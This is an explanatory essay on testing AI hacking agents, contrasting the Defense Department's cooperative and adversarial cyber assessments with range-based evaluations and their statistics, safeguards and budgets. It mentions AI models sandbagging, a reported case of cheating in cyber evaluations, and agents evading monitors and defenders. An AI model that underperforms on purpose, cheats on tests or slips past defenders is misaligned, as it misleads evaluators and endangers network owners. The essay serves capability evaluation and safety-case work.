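# Testing AI hacking agents in two stages: full cooperation first, live defenders second

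## The Defense Department's two-stage test and how AI hacking agents are tested now

When the US Defense Department buys a weapon or an information system that exchanges data with other machines, it tests in two stages how well the system withstands cyber attacks. In the first, the Cooperative Vulnerability and Penetration Assessment (CVPA, or cooperative assessment), a team looks for weaknesses with the help of the people who run the system. In the second, the Adversarial Assessment (AA), a team attacks as a real enemy would, while users do their ordinary work and defenders try to stop the intrusion. The department has tested in this order since 2014.

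AI developers and governments now face a similar testing problem. Some AI systems can break into computer networks with little or no human help, and the people responsible for such a system need to know how far it would get. The department's procedure is an obvious one to borrow because its testers have spent more than a decade on closely related work. But they wrote it to judge networks rather than intruders, so some of it does not carry over.

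### Basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and commands over many steps to reach a goal set by a person. The goal might be to get a file from a remote server. The agent plans, acts, reads the result and tries again, for hours if its budget allows.

Evaluators usually run AI hacking agents on a cyber range, an isolated, simulated network for attack and defence tests. The attacker can't affect real organisations as long as the isolation holds, and evaluators can reset the network and run the same attack again. The Defense Department, which now issues its rules under the name Department of War, has a set of these ranges. Under its *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), test organisations should use the National Cyber Range Complex whenever reasonable. The complex has several sites in the United States and is free for them to use.

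A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission, to show the owner how it can be done. The testers typically try to find as many weaknesses as they can. A red team also breaks in with permission, but it imitates a particular enemy and pursues that enemy's goal. It may need only one weakness to do this, and much of the value lies in seeing whether anybody notices the break-in.

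The people who should notice an attack often work in a security operations centre. Its analysts watch an organisation's networks, sort alerts from monitoring software, and act when an alert turns out to be a real intrusion.

### The cooperative assessment

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) established both stages. DOT&E is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official (and office) who approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. Any system with a two-way data connection to an outside network has to go through both stages. For other systems, the military's test agencies propose how much testing to do and DOT&E approves it case by case. A "system" here includes the operators and maintainers, their training and their procedures, as well as the hardware and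 software.

A vulnerability assessment and penetration testing team carries out the cooperative assessment openly. The testers read the system's documents, inspect the site, interview staff, run automated scans, try passwords and use exploitation tools where those apply. They should do this where the system will operate, with representative operators and administrators present. No one is assigned to resist them. The testers consider how each weakness affects the unit's ability to detect an intruder, react and restore service, but they infer this from their findings and do not test it against live defenders.

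DOT&E wanted two sets of data. The first is a compliance baseline of sixteen checks, each tied to a control in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. The checks include whether administrators promptly close accounts that are no longer needed, whether default passwords have been changed, and whether audit records hold enough to establish when, where and by whom a malicious event happened. The second set covers attacks. Testers describe each vulnerability and assign it a severity code. For each technique they try, they record the starting point, whether it worked, how long it took and how hard it was. They also record how many passwords they tried to crack, how many they cracked, and why each cracked password was weak.

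DOT&E graded a technique's difficulty by the kind of person who could carry it out. "Low" means someone with no formal training or material support could do it. "Medium" requires some of both, and "high" requires state-of-the-art training with ample support, such as a nation state provides. Because the scale ranks human attackers, AI agents make it less reliable. An untrained person with a capable agent may be able to carry out techniques that DOT&E would have graded "medium" in 2014.

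From the cooperative assessment, the owners learn what the system's significant weaknesses are and how easily someone could exploit them. The findings can also stand in for an enemy's reconnaissance in the adversarial assessment that follows, because a real enemy may study a target for a long time before striking, and a test team seldom has that time.

### The adversarial assessment

The attackers in this stage are a team certified by the National Security Agency. They play a threat that the intelligence community has validated, which in practice limits them to what a plausible enemy could do, and they attack the system by several routes. DOT&E asked for a test design that shows how vulnerability changes with the attacker's level of experience, so that a commander could see what an amateur would achieve and what a state would. By 2018 the office had moved towards testing against stronger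 attackers, and its guidance for test planners, *Cybersecurity OT&E*, says that an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems.

The other side consists of representative users and operators, the local network defenders, and defenders elsewhere who protect the wider networks. The system runs in its operational configuration and carries out a representative mission with the expected traffic. DOT&E also wanted the test to include outside organisations that defend networks connected to the system, and it wanted the defenders to have the same roles they would have in service. Defenders may therefore do whatever their job normally allows, such as quarantining a machine, reporting upwards or restoring from a backup. If they had unusual powers, or if many of them were missing, the test would not show how the real unit performs.

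If the attackers cannot safely attack the live system, the testers may move the attack to a cyber range or another closed environment. They must first show that this environment represents the live system fairly. They may also issue a white card, a simulated event that lets the test continue past a point the attackers could not pass.

The data read like an incident log with a clock running. The 2014 memorandum from DOT&E has entries for these things:

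- each hostile action, with its starting position, difficulty, duration and outcome
- the time defenders took to detect each intrusion, and the means by which they did so
- each defensive action, who took it, and the time until they had dealt with the intrusion
- the time taken to restore each capability that the attack degraded
- the loss in whatever numbers already measure the system's performance of its mission

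When nobody can measure the loss directly, independent experts grade it as minor, major or severe. The effect on the unit's mission carries the most weight, because the test is meant to find out whether a unit with this system can still do its job. By this standard, an intruder who delays a single order at a bad moment has achieved more than one who takes over a server and disrupts nothing. Systems that handle money also get a Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessment, in which the cyber team works with an accounting firm to assess possible fraud.

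| | Cooperative assessment (CVPA) | Adversarial assessment (AA) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Vulnerability assessment and penetration testing team | NSA-certified team playing a validated threat |
| Access and documents | System documents, site inspection, staff interviews, scans | The team's own reconnaissance, plus cooperative findings where needed |
| Defenders and users | Know of the test and help with it | Do their normal jobs; detect, respond and restore |
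| Data returned | Sixteen compliance checks; vulnerabilities with severity; outcome, time and difficulty of each technique; password results | Attack log; times to detect, mitigate and restore; white cards; loss of mission performance |
| What the department learns | Where the system is weak and how hard the weaknesses are to exploit | Whether a unit can carry out its mission under attack |

### From the 2014 memorandum to the interim guidebook

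The August 2014 memorandum replaced the six-step process described in DOT&E memoranda from 2009 to 2013 with the two-stage test. In April 2018, DOT&E issued a new version under the same title, *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018). It kept both assessments and incorporated several separate documents, including the military's manual for certifying red teams.

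The 2014 text describes two phases of testing. In the 2018 guidance from DOT&E, each assessment is closer to a body of information that one or more events must supply. A cooperative assessment can be a single event, a series of events, or part of another test, as long as the data are complete at the end. The office still wanted the cooperative work to come before the adversarial work, with time for repairs in between. But a programme could now gather its evidence in pieces, so the two stages were less clearly separate blocks of time.

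On 9 December 2024 the Department of Defense's manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) cancelled the April 2018 memorandum. The manual covers every kind of threat to a military system, from missiles to electromagnetic attack to AI-based threats, with cyber as one heading among several. It keeps both cooperative and adversarial tests. According to its table of seventeen activities, programmes repeat cooperative testing for successive acquisition decisions, but whether they repeat adversarial events is "pathway dependent", meaning that it varies with the route by which the department buys the system.

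The manual removed the detailed procedure, and DOT&E restored it in a *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* in early 2025. According to the *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test force, the guidebook is an interim document that supersedes the 2018 memorandum, incorporates and expands its guidance, and has separate appendices on the data that testers must collect in each of the two assessments. The department intends to replace it with joint guidance that covers both developmental testing, which engineers use while a system is still being built, and operational testing, in which military units try the finished product.

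The Navy's advice suggests that testers give up the adversarial stage when time is short. For a quick-reaction assessment, OPTEVFOR tells its teams to consider a tailored cooperative assessment. For an unfinished system, it suggests limiting the work to a period of vulnerability discovery. A programme with no earlier cyber testing of this kind still needs both stages.

The Defense Department's two test offices were already planning to align their cyber testing in June 2023, when they gave a briefing hosted by CSIAC (2023), a department information centre. Their slides showed the planned joint scheme alongside the existing six phases of cyber testing, in which the cooperative and adversarial assessments are phases five and six. In July 2025, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) still described a joint guidebook as a future publication, although the developmental testers had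 published their own guidebook the month before.

The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026, covers only developmental testing and does not replace operational testing. Its approach is rather different from that of the two assessments. Testers work in a cycle of test, fix and test again, and they mix cooperative and adversarial tactics, sometimes within one planned event. The department notes that this is often called "purple team testing" and warns testers not to let the two kinds of activity interfere with each other. Even the adversarial part is collaborative, because test time is scarce. Testing on a closed range does not require a certified red team.

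In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals", so more change may be coming. The office sent the report to Congress on 13 March 2026, according to its news page, and Amy Henninger was sworn in as its new director the same month. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of the joint guidance. The December 2024 manual remains in force, and the Department of War's July 2026 rules for offensive tools still require testers to follow it. The interim guidebook gives testers the details of the cooperative and adversarial assessments.

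### When the attacker is the thing under test

The Defense Department's test uses attackers to evaluate a system, while a test of an AI hacking agent uses a network and its defenders to evaluate the attacker. In the department's test, the National Security Agency certifies the attackers and intelligence analysts validate the threat they play. An evaluator who built the range for an AI agent already has most of what a cooperative assessment produces, because the evaluator put the weaknesses there. Cooperation therefore has to help the evaluator learn what the agent can do with full information, good tools and enough time, and it has to come from the agent's developer as much as from the network's owner. Someone must also vouch for the defenders, as the National Security Agency now does for red teams, because careless defenders make the agent look more capable than it is. Poor equipment makes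 a red team's target look safer than it is, but it makes an AI agent itself look safer, and the people who rely on that result may have little contact with the test.

The July 2026 instruction from the Department of War covers the testing of the department's own offensive cyber tools, including AI-enabled ones. It lists about two dozen considerations. Some, such as performance and reliability, apply to any equipment. Others apply only to intrusion tools: detectability (how readily someone could discover the tool), attribution (whether the evidence would lead back to its source), and "co-optability" (the chance that somebody else could take the tool and reuse it). Evaluators must be able to judge independently and must document the conditions under which the tool would fail. Testers assess hazards to critical infrastructure before they finalise a test plan.

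The instruction does not name the cooperative or the adversarial assessment, but this is only weak evidence that the department declined to apply its sequence to attackers. The instruction is meant to give commanders confidence that a tool will work when they need it, whereas people who test AI agents for safety usually want to know how much damage an agent could do in the wrong hands. The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software, which on a plain reading would leave out a public AI model used without modification.

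### How evaluators test AI agents now

Most tests of AI hacking agents take place on ranges with no live defenders. Evaluators give the agent a goal several steps away across the network, limit its time or computing budget, and count the steps it completes. They repeat the run because the same agent can do well once and badly the next time. A range may have monitoring software, but no one reads its alerts or cuts off the agent's access.

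Leaving out defenders mattered little while agents stalled early, because an agent that cannot cross an undefended network will not cross a defended one either. The strongest agents now complete some of these ranges, including ones that the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has used. The score can't distinguish between agents with full marks, even though their abilities may differ greatly.

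The more serious gap is that typical range tests record only the first item on DOT&E's list for the adversarial assessment, which covers what the agent did, how long it took and whether it worked. They do not record the times to detect, mitigate and restore, because there are no defenders to do those things. An agent that sets off every alarm on the network therefore gets the same score as one that nobody would have noticed. Range tests also fall short of the cooperative assessment. Neither involves resistance, but the agent commonly gets only a goal and a starting point, while the department's testers get documents, interviews and help from administrators. A middling score is hard to interpret because the agent may lack the ability, or may only have lacked information that a determined attacker would have had.

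An evaluator who wants to do better could choose among three designs. The first follows the department. It begins with a cooperative stage, in which the agent gets full information, suitable tools and help, and then moves to an adversarial stage, in which live defenders (people or AI agents) watch the network during the attack and try to stop the intruder. The second puts the agent in front of defenders straight away, on the grounds that this is the situation people care about. The third mixes the two stages, as the department's developmental testers do. Live defenders are likely to be the expensive part of any of these designs. Should tests of AI hacking agents copy the department's order?

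## Deciding what each stage should show

Whether to copy the department's order depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make at the end. AI developers have already written many of these claims into their safety frameworks as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected the thresholds its members set for cyber attacks. Most concern models that either let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out whole attacks by themselves. A range test of an AI agent is mainly relevant to the second kind.

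Some thresholds also describe the target. In the Forum's table, OpenAI's "high" level includes end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Meta's lowest level covers the takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login. A network can have both with nobody monitoring it, so before building anything, the evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about a well-configured network or one that somebody is also defending. The Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on what security best practice is.

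A developer who wants to release a model would usually like to claim that it falls below the threshold. The formal version of this claim is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives part of a safety case for cyber attacks. It uses an inability argument, that the model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The alternatives are a control argument, that the safeguards would stop the model, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do the harmful thing but reliably won't. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues chose inability as the simplest and best understood, and noted that developers were already largely relying on it, explicitly or not. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches its example in the same form.

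In the template, the developer first picks the easiest ways the model could enable serious harm, reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage anything harder. The developer then chooses test tasks to represent each one, sets a pass mark and runs the model. Finally, the developer shows that the evaluation drew out the model's full ability, and much of the argument's strength depends on this step.

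### What success and failure support

A claim that an agent cannot carry out an attack should rest on a test that gives the agent every advantage. If the agent fails with a map of the network, good tools, plenty of time and no opposition, it should also fail without these advantages. This reasoning assumes that help doesn't make the agent perform worse, which is usually true, though a long document can mislead an agent. It also assumes that the test range is no harder to attack than the networks the claim covers.

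Even then, a few failures are weak evidence that an agent can't succeed. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures out of ten can't rule out that success rate. A 26% success rate would be useful to an attacker with a hundred possible victims.

Findings that a model can't do something also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on an industrial control system. It warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The institute later reported that a newer saved version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Results also depend on the computing budget. The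 institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that multiplying the budget by the same factor produced roughly the same further progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. A failure therefore shows only what the agent could not do within its budget, and any measured capability ceiling is a lower bound on the real one.

Success with full help is weak evidence that an agent could succeed against a real target, where it would have less information and somebody might cut off its access. Success on an undefended range has a similar limit. In April, Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not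 be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

With live defenders, by contrast, a success is more informative than a failure. One success without cheating shows that the agent can beat defenders of that quality, even if it fails on other days. Somebody has to read the record of a run before counting it, because a July 2026 notice in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. An agent that fails may have tripped one well-placed alarm or met an unusually alert analyst, and it might get through next week.

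Using such a failure in a safety case raises a further problem, because the developer can maintain the safeguards on its own model but cannot control who defends the networks an attacker might choose. The argument that defenders stopped the agent holds only for victims whose defenders are about as good as those in the test, and many hospitals and small firms have nobody watching their networks at all.

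The cooperative stage is most useful when the agent fails and the adversarial stage when it succeeds, which is a good reason to run both. Testers now learn less from the cooperative stage about the strongest models than they once did, because those models tend to pass it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

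### Three meanings of "cooperative"

DOT&E's 2014 memorandum called the cooperative assessment an "overt and cooperative examination" of the system. In practice, "cooperative" means that the testers get information about the target, they get help from people and tools, and the defenders stand aside. Nobody in the department needed to separate these three kinds of help, since the people who run the system supply most of the cooperation. When the attacker is an AI agent, the three kinds come from different people, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

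| Kind of cooperation | In the cooperative assessment (CVPA) | In a test of an AI agent | Who supplies it to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | System documents, site inspection, staff interviews, scans | Network map, list of weaknesses, passwords | Whoever built the range |
| Help from people and tools | Administrators on hand, exploitation tools | Tools suited to the model, a large budget, human hints, switched-off safeguards | The model's developer and the evaluator |
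| Defenders who stand aside | Staff know of the test and nobody resists | No defenders, or defenders who watch without acting | Whoever runs the defence |

A person can help an agent much as an administrator answers a tester's questions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes staff at the AI Security Institute working with a model on a hard cyber task to see what it takes for the model to solve it. Between the agent's steps, a person can suggest something different to try. Staff judge how close the agent is to solving the task rather than scoring it, but this still distinguishes an agent that needed one hint from one that was far from a solution.

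The department's procedure has no equivalent of switching off safeguards, because a human penetration tester does not refuse the job halfway through. A public AI model often does, or a filter blocks the request, so evaluators who want to measure maximum capability remove these obstacles. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested maximal cyber capability without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that it uses in its products. Such a test does not show whether a member of the public could get the same performance from the product. That depends on how well the safeguards hold, which needs a separate test.

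Zero Energy shows how existing tests mix cooperative and uncooperative conditions. The models had their cyber safeguards disabled and no security team was watching, so the test was cooperative in two senses. But no human helped them, the institute had not planted a route through the network for them to find, and they were supposed to work out the target for themselves. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that a set-up error then gave GPT-6.2 Astra unintended help, in the form of a head start, in a test that it passed 12 times out of 12. An evaluator who records the three kinds of cooperation separately can say how much each result depends on them, which the single label "cooperative" would hide.

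### Who has a reason to cooperate

A cooperative assessment helps a weapons programme even when it finds weaknesses, because engineers can repair them before the adversarial assessment instead of learning of them from an enemy.

An AI developer has more mixed motives. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may have to add safeguards or hold back the release, so a thorough search for the model's best performance costs money and may lead to further costs. Goemans and colleagues list this among the ways their own template could fail: evaluators may have an incentive, possibly commercial, to choose tasks that the model does badly. Weak effort also lowers the model's score and is harder to spot, because a test with mediocre tools and a small budget looks much like an honest one.

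Developers do have reasons to cooperate. Some sell to security teams, who are more likely to buy a model with a strong hacking score, and a developer who underestimates a model will choose the wrong safeguards. Some clearly do cooperate, since an outside body like the AI Security Institute could hardly test OpenAI's models with safeguards disabled if the company objected.

The model may also fail to cooperate. A refusal does little harm to the test because it appears in the transcript, and the evaluator can ask for a version without safeguards. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is worse because it looks like inability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it. As a precaution, they suggested training the model further on examples of successful work (fine-tuning), which should bring out hidden skills, though they acknowledged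 it could fail. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the results of testing ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

All of these problems make the evaluator more likely to conclude wrongly that the agent cannot carry out an attack. The department has some protection because a separate, certified team carries out the adversarial assessment and may find what the cooperative testers missed. An AI evaluator doesn't automatically have this protection. If the same badly equipped agent goes on to face live defenders, the error carries over, and if the evaluator stops after a failed cooperative stage, nobody corrects it. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of the elicitation work and the transcripts, and pass marks strict enough to allow for an attacker who gets more out of the model than the evaluator did.

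### Why the agent does worse in the second stage

The main objection to copying the department's sequence is that it changes help and defence at the same time. The agent has information and faces no opposition in the cooperative stage, then loses both advantages in the adversarial stage. If it succeeds less often, the evaluator can't tell which change was responsible.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same agent ten times in each of four conditions. "Helped" means the agent gets full information about the network, and "defended" means live defenders try to stop it.

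| Successful runs out of 10 (invented numbers) | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 9 | 4 |
| Unhelped | 5 | 1 |

An evaluator who runs only the two stages sees the agent succeed nine times with a map and no defenders, then once with defenders and no map. These results don't show how much of the drop came from the defenders and how much from losing the map. If the defenders were useless and the agent couldn't find its way without a map, the helped agent would still succeed nine times against defenders, and the unhelped agent would succeed only once on an undefended network. If the map made no difference, the defenders caused the whole drop. The two possibilities call for different precautions. If the agent lacked only a map, a leaked network diagram would make it dangerous, and hiring more analysts would not help. If the defenders stopped it, any network without them is exposed.

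The other two cells show how much each change contributes, though the split depends on which change comes first. Taking away the information reduces the agent's successes on the undefended network from 9 to 5, and adding the defenders then reduces them to 1. It is equally valid to add the defenders first, which reduces the helped agent's successes from 9 to 4, and then take away the information, which reduces them to 1. The defenders account for four of the eight lost successes in the first order and five in the second, because they have more successes to prevent when the attacker is well informed.

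These figures don't clearly show whether lack of help and the presence of defenders make each other worse. If the two losses simply added up, the agent would succeed 9 − 4 − 5 = 0 times without help and against defenders, so its one success is slightly better than expected. If each change instead left a fixed fraction of the successes, five ninths and four ninths, the agent would succeed about 2.2 times, so its one success is slightly worse than expected. I would therefore be wary of any single "interaction" figure, and the four counts are more useful to a reader.

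The helped and defended cell may matter most for a serious threat. An attacker who has bought or stolen a description of the network succeeds against the defenders four times in ten, while the two-stage path would have shown a success rate of one in ten.

Ten runs per cell are too few to support all of this, however. The full drop from 9 to 1 is very unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a probability of about 0.001). For the drop from 9 to 5, the same test gives 0.14, which most statisticians would not accept as evidence of a difference. An evaluator would need at least twenty runs per cell to detect a gap of that size reliably.

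The department can accept the objection because it uses the cooperative assessment to find weaknesses, not to measure a success rate. When the red team works from the cooperative findings, the adversarial assessment comes closer to the helped and defended cell. The department could hardly fill all four cells with human attackers, since a team that has studied the map can't forget it. An evaluator can wipe an AI agent's memory before every run, but human defenders remember earlier runs, so repeat runs need new networks or new defenders.

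"Help" still includes both information and tools, and varying them separately would double the number of cells to eight. It seems better to vary only the information and give the agent the best tools and budget, with safeguards switched off, in every cell. Poor tools would lower all the scores, and a determined attacker can improve on them later.

### Comparing the designs

Researchers have already varied each factor alone. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the agent knew, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same networks with and without AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also comes closest to a staged test, because it first checked its attacker on undefended networks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, calls for tests that measure what an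 agent and its tools achieve, how visible the activity is to the company providing the model, and which controls change the outcome. Finding out which controls matter requires runs with and without them, as in the four cells. None of this work pairs a fully helped stage with an unhelped one against live defenders, as the two-stage sequence would.

A single realistic test, with no help and live defenders, spends the whole budget on the situation people worry about, and a success needs little further argument. Ghanem has said that an agent's ability to avoid being caught by a monitoring system is probably the first thing he would check. But if the agent succeeds once in ten attempts, or never, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was weak or the defenders were strong, and the answer may change with the next model. The result also depends heavily on the rules for the defenders. *Cybersecurity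 AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in hacking contests. Defending agents patched their machines in 54.3% of cases and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%, but the defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints.

An undefended test is cheap to run, easy to repeat and good for comparing models. If the agent clearly fails even though the evaluator tried hard to help it, this may be the only test needed. Harder ranges may postpone the point at which models get full marks. For example, Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can't separate the two successors from each other.

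The two-stage sequence gives the evaluator one result near the agent's ceiling and one under realistic conditions, and the evaluator can skip the more expensive second stage if the agent fails the first. It can't show why the two results differ. At ten runs per cell, the sequence takes ten undefended and ten defended runs, while the full four-cell design takes twenty of each.

A smaller fix is to add only the cell with no help and no defenders. This takes ten more runs on the existing range and no extra time from defenders. In the invented example, the evaluator would then see 9, 5 and 1 successes, and could attribute the first drop of four to the missing information and the second to the defenders. This design leaves out the well-informed attacker who faces live defenders. If the claim concerns a state that has studied its target for months, the evaluator would do better to include that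 cell and give up some of the others.

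## Running the cooperative stage

Before any run in the cooperative stage counts, the evaluator should decide and write down the safeguards, the tools and budget, the information the agent receives, the number of runs, when a person may step in, and when to stop trying for a better score. Each choice affects the result, and an evaluator who decides afterwards can easily pick whatever gives a convenient answer.

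Two bodies of published work together cover most of how to run the cooperative stage. For AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University gave six AI systems three different amounts of information about the same targets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran strong models with their safeguards off on a series of increasingly difficult ranges.

### Switching off the safeguards

A public model usually has two barriers to being used for hacking. The first is a classifier outside the model that blocks dangerous requests, which the developer can disable for a trusted tester. The second is the model's training to refuse such requests. This is harder to remove, and the evaluator may need the developer to provide a version that was trained differently. A few trial runs will show whether the agent now attempts the whole task.

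Evaluators without the developer's help have to accept some refusals. In AgentCyberRange, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 12 trials on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its success rates. A full set of network trials at one information level is 24 (eight networks, three attempts each), so the refusals may have removed up to half of a set. Leaving them out does little harm if the model refuses at random, but if it refuses more often on some networks than on others, the remaining trials are no longer a fair sample. Counting refusals as failures shows fairly well what the public would get from the model, but it gives a poor estimate of the model's ability. In a cooperative stage, it is better to have the safeguards removed and run those trials again.

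### Tools and budget

A model needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands and keeps track of its work. Liu and colleagues used the developer's own harness where there was one, so GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code and Kimi 2.6 in Kimi Code. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code, another company's harness. All six systems got the same attacker's machine, with standard penetration-testing tools, extra tools the researchers chose from experience, and short instructions for using them.

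An evaluator should use the same set-up for every model when ranking them, but fit it to each model when measuring the most that model can do. AISI said it may have slightly understated the abilities of models whose weights anyone can download because it had not tuned its tests for them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Specialised software does not always help, though. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, on some hard cases that all six systems had failed, and it also failed them with the same tools and budget.

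Evaluators can limit an agent's steps, time, or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and that developers charge for). AgentCyberRange allowed 150 steps for an attack on a web application, 500 for an attack on a network, and two hours for either. Network runs averaged 111 minutes for GLM 5.1 and 104 for Kimi 2.6, so many of them must have come close to the time limit or hit it, which means these models' scores partly measure how fast they work.

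Token limits matter at least as much. The AI Security Institute has often given models five attempts at each of its short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that, with this limit, the length of task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. In July it repeated the analysis with higher limits and found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million, as quoted in Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. A tight limit therefore lowers individual scores and makes the whole field appear to improve more slowly, presumably because newer models make better use of a long run.

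Generous token budgets are affordable. The Decoder reports AISI's figures, which put the cost of a range run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Estimates made in advance can be far too high. One writer priced a run of that length with Mythos Preview at $12,500, but Crosley points out that this charges every token at the rate for text the model writes, five times the rate for text it reads. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, extrapolated from the cost of an earlier model to get roughly $880. An evaluator who used the higher figure might plan only one or two runs when they could afford ten.

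### How much to tell the agent

AgentCyberRange is the most useful source here because its information levels are explicit. Six security experts helped build it. The web half contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications: 18 previously undisclosed, 56 already public, and 36 that the researchers added. The network half has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 are on an attack route and 113 are decoys. The agent starts at an entry point and tries to take over as much of the network as it can, which is called post-exploitation. A program checks each claimed success against evidence on the target.

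| Level | Web tasks: what the agent knows | Network tasks: what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the application | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the internal network |
| 2 | Also the type of weakness on each page | Also the specific weaknesses, with hints such as where to find leaked passwords |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the six systems. Between level 0 and level 2, its average success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on network tasks. Testing only at level 0 would have shown about half the web success rate it reached with better information.

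The kind of information mattered as well as the amount. On web tasks, most systems improved substantially, by up to 21.8 percentage points, when they learned which pages were vulnerable. Learning the type of weakness as well added less. On network tasks, a map of the network helped several systems little, while learning the specific weaknesses helped more clearly. A network map alone is therefore not "full information", and an evaluator who supplied only the map might wrongly conclude that knowledge of the target makes no difference.

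Even at level 2, GPT-5.5 failed on more than half of the network tasks. Liu and colleagues examined failures at the lower levels and found that agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness. After taking over a machine, they also neglected to search it for information that would give them access to the next one. Giving agents a list of weaknesses fixes the first problem but only part of the second.

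To support a claim that an agent cannot carry out an attack, the evaluator should give it the highest level of information available. Some runs with no information are also worth doing, so that the evaluator can later separate the effect of the information from that of the defenders. A range without planted weaknesses has no ready-made level 2, because nobody knows the way in until an agent finds it. The evaluator can still hand over design documents and, once a strong model has succeeded, give its route to weaker ones.

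The three attempts at each task varied a good deal.

| Success at level 0 (%) | Web: average of three attempts | Web: solved at least once | Network: average of three attempts | Network: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (refusals left out) | 14.5 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 20.9 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
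| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 19.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 12.2 |

GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web vulnerabilities in at least one attempt, but only 17 in two or more. On one network it attacked the same vulnerable service twice, failing once with a ready-made tool and another time taking over the machine with attack code it wrote itself. The average is the column to quote for an attacker with a single chance at a particular victim, while "solved at least once" suits an attacker who can keep trying and is closer to the most the agent can do.

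The scoring also missed some real successes. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, but got no credit because the flaw was not among the 110 on the list. Agents also repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs, but lost no points for it. Evaluators should keep these logs to estimate what defenders would have noticed.

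A few of the networks also ran antivirus software, and in some a defending AI agent reacted to suspicious behaviour. That is a reasonable way to make a benchmark realistic, but in a cooperative stage it would be better to have them record activity without acting on it, so that the evaluator can tell that the defences didn't cause a failure.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

On AISI's ranges the agent has a large budget and its safeguards are off, but it gets very little information about the target.

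The AI Security Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps, and never finished. Its runs ended between steps 11 and 22, according to Bowley. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that later in the spring a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

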